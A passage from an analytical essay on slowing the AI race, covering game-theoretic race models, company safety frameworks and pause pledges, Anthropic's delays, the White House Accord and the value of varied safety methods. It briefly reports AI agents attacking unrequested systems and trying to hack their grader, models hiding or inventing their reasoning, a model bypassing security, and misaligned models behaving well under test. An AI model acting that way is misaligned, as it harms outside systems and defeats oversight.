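The hurdle rises with the number of developers. If Π stays at three times B, the hurdle is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two developers would devote 11% of their compute to capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that developers share a fixed amount of danger. If each developer adds its own danger, the hurdle is highest with three developers and then falls, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

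### One cautious developer among three

Gan then holds one of the three developers at a slower pace and lets the other two choose their best response. For comparison, the last two columns show what happens if a common rule holds all three to that pace:

| Cautious developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance under a common rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
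|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one developer almost stops, its rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%. Risk falls by 18 percentage points, but only four of those points come from the rivals' response. Gan makes each developer responsible for a third of the hazard, so risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had changed nothing.

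The rivals respond because the cautious developer has practically left the contest, which gives each of them a nearly even chance of the prize instead of one in three. They now have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from going faster, so the hurdle for each falls from 8.3% to about 7.5%. That is still far too high for them to join the cautious developer. A voluntary pledge by all three to go at the slower pace would fail for the same reason, because an extra month at that pace is worth only 0.25% and any of them would gain by speeding up again.

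### Safety quotas and open findings

Requiring more safety research reduces risk much less without a limit on speed. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the racing developers put the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers. Risk falls from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of safety research yielded 25% more knowledge and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers have less reason to wait once safety knowledge has removed more of the danger, so they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, won't slow the race because it doesn't limit speed.

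More surprisingly, complete openness would slow every developer down. If they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, they would work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so speed would no longer help win the prize. Each developer's research would also move the shared frontier, changing the hazard and the arrival date in the same proportion. Each would therefore compare the full benefit of a month's delay with the full loss from it, and its hurdle would fall to r, as under a common rule.

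This works only if publication is immediate and complete. A delay gives the discoverer a head start, and secret research restores the private reward for speed. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings. The hazard in the model is AI escaping human control, so the model also leaves out criminals who might read the findings. Gan assumes the prize would be just as large if everybody had the same technology, but developers with identical products would probably have to cut their prices.

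### If the technology is less dangerous

Many people would consider a 75% chance of catastrophe far too high, so Gan repeats the main calculations with a 25% chance at full speed:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| A racing developer's hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Compared with a common rule's hurdle | 33 times | 6.9 times |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
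| Research share if speed didn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |

A common rule now removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Taking away the reward for speed also closes less of the gap, 69% instead of 91%. Those percentages depend on taking away the reward first, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates also overreacts to the prize. If Gan first makes developers count all of the danger, taking away the reward then closes only 20% of the gap instead of 39%.

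Gan gives no figure for one developer's restraint at the lower risk, but the direct effect can be calculated from how the model divides the hazard. If one of three developers adopted the common rule's pace and its rivals didn't react, the risk would fall from 25% to about 18.5%, which is nearly a third of the common rule's benefit. One developer's restraint would therefore remove fewer percentage points than it would at the higher risk, but not necessarily a smaller share of the common rule's benefit.

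When the risk is below about 12%, developers in the model race even without a prize for coming first. At a 10% risk, an extra month is worth 0.63% when half of compute goes to research. That is less than the 0.75% hurdle for three developers with no such prize, so impatience and the sharing of danger are enough to make them hurry. A common rule would still slow them down, since its hurdle is only 0.25%. Surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5–10%, although Gan points out that the risk from a full-speed race should be higher than these estimates, which also cover slower development.

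### A rival that learns from the leader

A leader's restraint can also slow a rival that doesn't intend to cooperate, because the rival has less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign developer that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to learn as the gap closes. The AI Futures Project similarly expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to train their own models on.

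A developer that restrains itself can still increase the risk to the world. Gan tests a monthly limit on risk and a rule that lets developers use only older models for AI research. Both policies make a catastrophe at the leading developer less likely but raise the global risk if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, which lets the follower catch up when both have very powerful systems.

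During an agreed pause, each country needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes. Chips keep accumulating, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 after two years. By then, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. The two sides could sustain the pause for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring cost half as much. If it cost twice as much, they couldn't sustain a pause at all. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up even at the start, which would make an agreement much harder to police.

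### Why the models disagree about rivals

Rivals slow down in some of these models, ignore the cautious developer in others, and occasionally speed up. Part of the reason is that when one developer slows slightly, the others become more likely to win the prize, which has two opposite effects. They have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution, but a little extra speed also gains them more, unless their chance of winning was already close to even. Gan shows that rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller.

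With two developers, N(N − 2) is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, the amount each developer keeps anyway, and with five, more than 15 times B. Gan's main example has three developers and a prize of exactly three times B, so a small act of restraint would have no effect on rivals. They respond in the table only because the cautious developer slows so drastically. If the prize were smaller, a modest slowdown by one developer could make the others race harder.

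Observation allows developers to make their restraint conditional. In Gan's model of three developers, each picks one research share for the whole race, so none can offer to slow down if the others do, or threaten to speed up again if they don't. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can do both, so they can reach full cooperation without a common rule if the danger is great enough and they see each other's progress soon enough. Gan's 27% therefore measures what a developer achieves by restraint alone, and restraint with a credible offer might achieve more.

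The effect of a commitment depends on what the developer commits to. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm promise to be cautious makes rivals slow down, according to UChicago Harris. But if the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's example were a constant 9% a year instead of growing with distance, an unconditional promise to pace would backfire. The rival could race without provoking a response, which would be worth 4.2 years of current profit, compared with 4.0 for pacing. A promise to pace only as long as the rival does would work much better. If the hazard were above 10%, the condition would be unnecessary because the rival would prefer to stay safe anyway.

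Developers may also hold back for reasons other than fear of a shared catastrophe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long because each wants to learn from the other's experiments. A rival that waits for this reason would probably deploy once another company had taken the first risk, so its restraint wouldn't show that it was willing to cooperate.

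The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some support to the models with conditional restraint, since players tended to copy their rival's last move. The researchers conclude that policy should make it less rewarding to answer one unsafe choice with another. But their players saw every move immediately, whereas AI developers often can't see what a rival is training.

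## What have developers done when caution was costly?

Developers learn about their rivals mostly from what those rivals publish, such as safety policies, release dates and occasional announcements that they are holding something back. Anthropic's strategy depends on rivals responding to such signals. Its leaders think other companies feel pressure to match good practices they can see, even when nobody forces them to.

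### The race to the top

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei describes how this "race to the top" is meant to work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Careful practices attract talented people, so rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. When a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, outsiders can oversee the industry better. He insists that the phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

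Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a safety measure can attract enough recruits to make up for its drawbacks, and rivals will copy it out of self-interest. The effect is probably strongest for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice. A long delay is less attractive to recruits, because many researchers want to work on the most capable models.

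Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he is not a neutral source. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who hope to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about those things.

Amodei admits that the strategy also has a tension, since a leading company sets a more influential example but also speeds up the whole field. He says the race to the top still works from further back, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could set its example from second place, it needn't lead, and that by leading it draws others into a race for capabilities as well as safety. He also considers Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in rivals reaching it. Whether the strategy helps on balance depends on how much more careful it makes other developers and how much it speeds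 them up, and nobody has measured either.

### How safety frameworks spread

The spread of written safety frameworks is easier to check. In these documents, a developer lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions it will take before its models reach them. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy divided models into levels of capability and required stronger safeguards at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

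Other developers followed within 17 months, but governments were asking for such documents too:

| Date | Framework | Government pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Britain had asked companies for their safety policies before the November summit |
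| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Days later, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta's Frontier AI Framework and a draft from xAI | The Seoul promise fell due |

OpenAI is the developer most likely to have imitated Anthropic. Its framework appeared three months after Anthropic's and had a similar structure, including levels of risk above which OpenAI would not continue development. But Britain's request could also explain the timing. The Seoul deadline is a more likely explanation for Meta's and xAI's frameworks, though developers might have had nothing to promise in Seoul if Anthropic hadn't shown what a framework looked like.

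The low short-term cost helps explain why so many companies agreed. In 2023 and 2024, few people thought existing models were close to the levels that demanded expensive precautions, so publishing a framework committed a company to very little. That changed in 2025. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May because it couldn't rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, but its models had reached similar capabilities at about the same time, and it had its own published promise to keep.

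The frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI. Legislators found it easier to require a practice that several companies had already shown to be feasible, and a law can bind developers that would never have adopted the practice voluntarily.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic dropped its framework's commitment to pause AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, in which Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

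This promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

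OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

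Developers have copied one another's exceptions as well as their precautions. Google DeepMind's framework treats some precautions as recommendations to the whole industry, because they do much less good if other developers don't apply them. Meta's promise to stop covers only models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic attack, so it doesn't apply if somebody else already offers a model that can do the same.

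These clauses differ from the conditional promises that work in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where a developer stays slow for as long as its rival does. The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind let a company take fewer precautions when its rivals are careless, but don't require it to take more when they are careful. A rival therefore gains nothing by being cautious, except that it gives the others no excuse to relax their precautions.

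On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. The company said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

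Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It replaces the automatic pause with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and provides for outside review. An appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise is much weaker than the old one because the same leaders judge whether both conditions hold, but it does put the duty to slow down on the developer that has the most room to do so.

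Anthropic's reasoning is sound but doesn't fully support its conclusion. A lone pause would still achieve part of what a common rule could, about a quarter in Gan's model of three developers. Anthropic would also have to show that losing its influence, staff and share of safety research would outweigh that benefit. That may be true, but it depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the companies that would replace it as leading developers.

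Abandoning the promise also made later promises less credible. In February, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to safety commitments from AI companies. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. This matters because an agreement to slow down together requires each company to trust the others to keep their word when slowing down becomes expensive. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, which may have improved it but also gave rivals less reason to rely on any particular version.

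### The first pacing essay

By September 2026, pressure to slow down was coming from inside the companies and from the public. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days.

Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that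 within six to twelve months a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The other steps require rivals and governments to act, and some forms of coordination between companies could be illegal without government support. Amodei believed that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI became critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk.

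His competitors responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early in the afternoon that developers needed to pace the frontier. Hassabis called the direction correct that evening but said the details needed work.

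The agreement was remarkable, but a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing an essay. Berkowitz points out that the companies also had a selfish reason to back a slowdown on their own terms, because some legislators were demanding a crackdown. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was just "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suited the companies.

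OpenAI appeared to give something up for safety when it postponed a stock market listing, but it did not go short of money. Altman said the company wouldn't sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Within weeks, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

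### The White House Accord

The companies made a joint promise at the White House on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

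1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

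The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Anthropic's example alone probably doesn't explain the accord, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests, and the president was asking companies to sign. The accord improves on voluntary imitation mainly by including companies that might not have followed Anthropic. Its main weakness is that a company can comply with every layer and still train its next model as fast as it likes.

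Outside evaluation spread faster than the frameworks had. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, six METR staff had employee-like access to the company by October. Anthropic couldn't veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

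OpenAI's announcement came two months after Amodei's commitment, which fits the race to the top. But the accord had called for outside evaluators in the meantime, and OpenAI needed to restore confidence after attacks by its agents. Evaluators also cost far less than a delay and, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, could reveal secret racing sooner.

### The case against Anthropic

On 19 November, Anthropic became the first company devoted solely to AI to go public. It raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to win investors, staff and public support while it races to build self-improving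 AI.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that the Center also accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The Center says the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about pausing is accurate, but the signatories exaggerate when they say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", since Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy on its website the day it took effect. The charge about self-improvement describes a real conflict, but Amodei accepts that conflict when he says that leading makes Anthropic's example more powerful, so the charge is damning only to someone who rejects his strategy. On lobbying, Amodei proposed compulsory testing and limits on speed twelve days later, which is evidence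 against the view that Anthropic wants weak rules but doesn't show what the company did about earlier bills.

The signatories agree on little besides Anthropic. They include leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so their agreement is not evidence that Anthropic should go either slower or faster. The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as racing, but singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. This shows another weakness in the race to the top. A company that advertises its caution invites people to hold it to a higher standard, which gives its rivals some reason to promise less.

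### The delay of November 2026

By then, safety problems were keeping some models from the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies and reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or invented accounts of it. Some staff thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

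An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An internal model can also help researchers build a stronger one. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Amodei's second essay followed on 30 November, and contained several measures that slow different parts of the process:

- **Release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. This costs sales but leaves the company's own researchers free to use the models.
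- **Training.** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. The next model will arrive later, but research on methods continues.
- **Use in research.** After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as an experiment. It aims directly at recursive self-improvement.

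Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment before it went further. OpenAI had also stopped training that autumn, but only after one of its models had bypassed its security. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's pause that a developer will accept a delay as a precaution before something goes wrong.

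Neither company was under a binding promise to act as it did, and Anthropic had removed such a promise nine months earlier. Restraint evidently doesn't require a formal commitment. But outsiders can't predict restraint that depends on what a company's leaders think at the time, so rivals can't safely base their plans on it.

### What six weeks achieves

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group used its computer model of AI progress, in which AI speeds up the research that produces stronger AI. The model gives a wide range of results, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates how far the arrival is pushed back.

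The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping research. Its staff and existing models can use the six weeks to find more efficient methods, which will benefit the run that starts in January. Losing two or three days out of 42 leaves the company with about 94% of the progress it would otherwise have made.

Waiting before using new models in research has a larger effect, because it applies again to each new model. If every model arrives a little late for work on its successor, the successor arrives late too, and the delays accumulate. The group estimates these median delays:

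| Waiting period for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In calculating these figures, the group assumed that developers would keep to the waiting period throughout the fastest phase of progress. For the longer period, it also generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. An experiment that Anthropic can end at any time may achieve much less.

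The estimate of two or three days and Amodei's description of six weeks as a very substantial delay can both be right, since customers who want the next model may have to wait the full six weeks even if Anthropic's research barely slows. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing six weeks of progress would cut that lead by 12–23%, while losing two or three days would cut it by about 1%. The delay therefore harms Anthropic's business more than its position in the race.

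The estimate also measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive without counting how much safer they are by then. Anthropic gets six weeks to protect its weights and improve alignment before the next run, and it has moved more than 100 staff to safety work. If those improvements mainly needed time, they are well worth losing two or three days of progress. Other developers could then do the same without falling far behind.

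RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's decision to stay in the race while asking everyone to slow down. Suppose, he says, that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if any competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but they are his own illustration. People at any company might believe that a good outcome is 20 points more likely if they build it than if a rival does, and if they all reason this way, no company will stop.

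Another commenter, Archimedes, asks how anybody could tell a real pause from a convenient one. Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks refining those models, in which case it would have given up little. Others reply that Anthropic would lose a great deal of trust if an employee exposed such a trick. The METR staff inside the company may be able to check, which shows why outside access matters for any promise to slow down.

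Lifland mainly objects that the delay is far too short for the problem. He commends Amodei for publishing his thoughts and supports his proposals for risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland believes this would take many years of slowing down, not one or two. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement between the two countries is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that America is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

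Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would have the government block a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. Anthropic has begun to consider speed separately from the danger of individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

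## Do varied approaches make a safe method likelier to be found?

A slower pace gives developers more time to find a reliable way to make advanced AI safe. Since nobody knows which method will work, several developers trying different methods may be more likely to find one that does than a single developer or several trying the same one.

### The value of several attempts

Suppose that four developers each try a different safety method. Each method has a 20% chance of working on advanced AI, and one method's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. The chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one works is 59%. If all four developers use the same method, the chance of success is 20%.

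Methods that look different can still depend on the same assumption. Training with human feedback and testing by human experts, for example, both stop working if people can't recognise when a very capable model has done something wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the four methods share one fate, so that either all of them work or none does. The chance of finding a method that works is then:

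0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 59% ≈ 40%

The same calculation for other numbers of methods gives:

| Different methods | Chance that one works if they are independent | Chance if there is a 50% risk of a shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 40% |
| 8 | 83% | 52% |
| 16 | 97% | 59% |

In the last column, adding more methods never raises the chance above 60%. A group with four such methods would gain more by making them fully independent than by finding four more of the same kind.

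These figures assume that a method is just as likely to work when its developers have only a quarter of the available chips and researchers. If the whole budget gives one method a 20% chance, dividing it among four independent methods is better only if each still has at least a 5.4% chance. With a 50% risk of a shared fate, each needs 8.9%. Splitting therefore makes sense when the first few researchers on a method achieve the most, but not when a method needs a large minimum effort. If four under-resourced projects each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is less than 8%.

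*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) examines when the US Air Force should pay for several solutions to the same problem. The case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which design was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. AI safety meets the first two conditions but only partly the third. Researchers can test a safety method cheaply on a small model, but it may fail on a much more capable one. A prototype of advanced AI may also be nearly as expensive and dangerous as the finished system.

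In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) found that when a few attempts are likely to be worth far more than the rest, the best number of attempts falls as each becomes more expensive. This result favours trying many methods on small models, where each attempt is less expensive, and only the most promising on the largest.

Competition won't necessarily produce the right number of attempts. In the model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing firms can easily duplicate too much. This can happen even when each firm does too little research, because too many firms enter the field.

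### Why researchers choose the same method

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more promising than guessing and building models, so every chemist uses it. But only guesswork could have revealed the structure, so they never find it. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the group would have done better to divide the work between the two methods.

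In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that n researchers succeed with a method is:

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited researchers, and k sets how quickly extra researchers help. Suppose that there are 60 researchers, k is 0.1, and p is 50% for the better method and 30% for the other. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that both methods can't succeed. The formulas then give:

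| How the researchers divide | Chance of finding the answer |
|---|---|
| All 60 use the better method | 50% |
| 33 use the better method and 27 the other, which is the best division | 76% |
| 39 use the better method and 21 the other, because each wants a prize | 75% |

In the last row, everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize. As more researchers choose a method, each one's chance of winning with it falls, until some of them do better by switching. Ambitious researchers can therefore do almost as well as they would under an ideal planner, and much better than conscientious researchers who all choose the method most likely to succeed.

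Kitcher's argument does not clearly support leaving the search for safety to competition, because AI developers are competing for a different prize. Kitcher's researchers win by finding the answer, while the largest reward in an AI race goes to whoever builds advanced AI first, whether or not that developer found the safety method. A neglected safety method attracts developers only if it also improves their products, reputation or recruitment.

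Ambition also fails to draw researchers to a method that needs many people before it produces anything, because one person who switches achieves nothing. As a remedy, Kitcher proposes laboratories whose directors can move a whole group at once. AI companies can do this, as Anthropic did when it moved staff to safety work. Several companies with independent leaders could therefore start lines of research that no researcher would find worthwhile alone.

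Urgency weakens the case for dividing the work. Kitcher considers two rival theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true. If everyone works on the true theory, the result is worth u₁, and if everyone works on the false one, they lose the same amount. If they divide and manage to settle the question, the result is worth a smaller amount, u₂. With p as the chance that a true theory overcomes its remaining problems, dividing is better if:

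p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose p is 50%. If the theories are 55% and 45% likely, dividing effort is better as long as u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. If they are 70% and 30% likely, u₂ must be more than four-fifths of u₁. A developer in a race places a high value on an immediate answer, so it has more reason to put all its effort into its favourite method.

### Settling on the wrong answer too early

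Medical researchers lost about 30 years by agreeing too soon about what causes stomach ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers gave up on a bacterial cause and worked on stomach acid instead. A Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria cause most ulcers. Researchers weren't careless to believe Palmer's study, which was large and seemed convincing, but too many of them accepted it at once.

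Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated how a group of scientists can settle on the worse of two methods. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. In some cases, groups were more reliable when their members knew less about one another's results, though they took longer to agree. If an unlucky early result reaches everybody, they may all abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the error.

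Stubborn scientists can also prevent this, because they keep testing a method after a bad result. But in simulations where scientists were both very stubborn and poorly informed, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Variety is useful for a while, but eventually people have to adopt the method that works.

The advice to communicate less is unreliable. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the advantage depends on the simulation's parameter values, and real communities rarely know which values apply to them. The benefit of temporary variety appears in a wider range of models, but *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that keeping researchers on different approaches can also delay agreement on a successful theory. In an AI race, someone could build advanced AI during such a delay, before researchers agree on how to control it.

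In Amodei's race to the top, as in a group where everyone sees every result, good and bad methods both spread quickly. Leike expected OpenAI's early alignment methods to fail on more capable models. If every developer still relies on those methods when they fail, there may be no alternative ready.

### Getting the method to the leader

A safety method is of little use if the developer that reaches advanced AI first doesn't have it. Suppose that the four developers in the first example are equally likely to win the race, and that each uses only its own method. The chance that the winner's method works is then 20%, exactly as if they had all used the same one. The benefit of variety comes entirely from cases where the winner adopts somebody else's method:

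| | Winner never adopts a rival's method | Adopts it half the time | Always adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent methods | 20% | 40% | 59% |
| 50% risk of a shared fate | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Four copies of one method | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The winner must also be able to tell which method works. Kitcher assumes that researchers recognise a correct answer, but a misaligned model may behave well during tests. If the winner knows about all four methods, can use only one and has to pick at random, its chance is back to 20%. It would do better to use several at once, because it then needn't know which one works. But that takes more time and money, and some methods may interfere with others.

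Secrecy can protect variety early in research, but eventually it prevents the winner from learning what works. Developers have commercial reasons to keep safety methods to themselves, since some also improve products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading developers are disclosing less.

As a reasonable compromise, each team could give its method a fair trial before publishing, and then describe failures as fully as successes. Palmer chose the wrong stain, and another laboratory could have discovered this by repeating the work with a different one. But a leading developer that fears being overtaken may still ignore a published method that would delay its next model by six months.

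### How different the developers are

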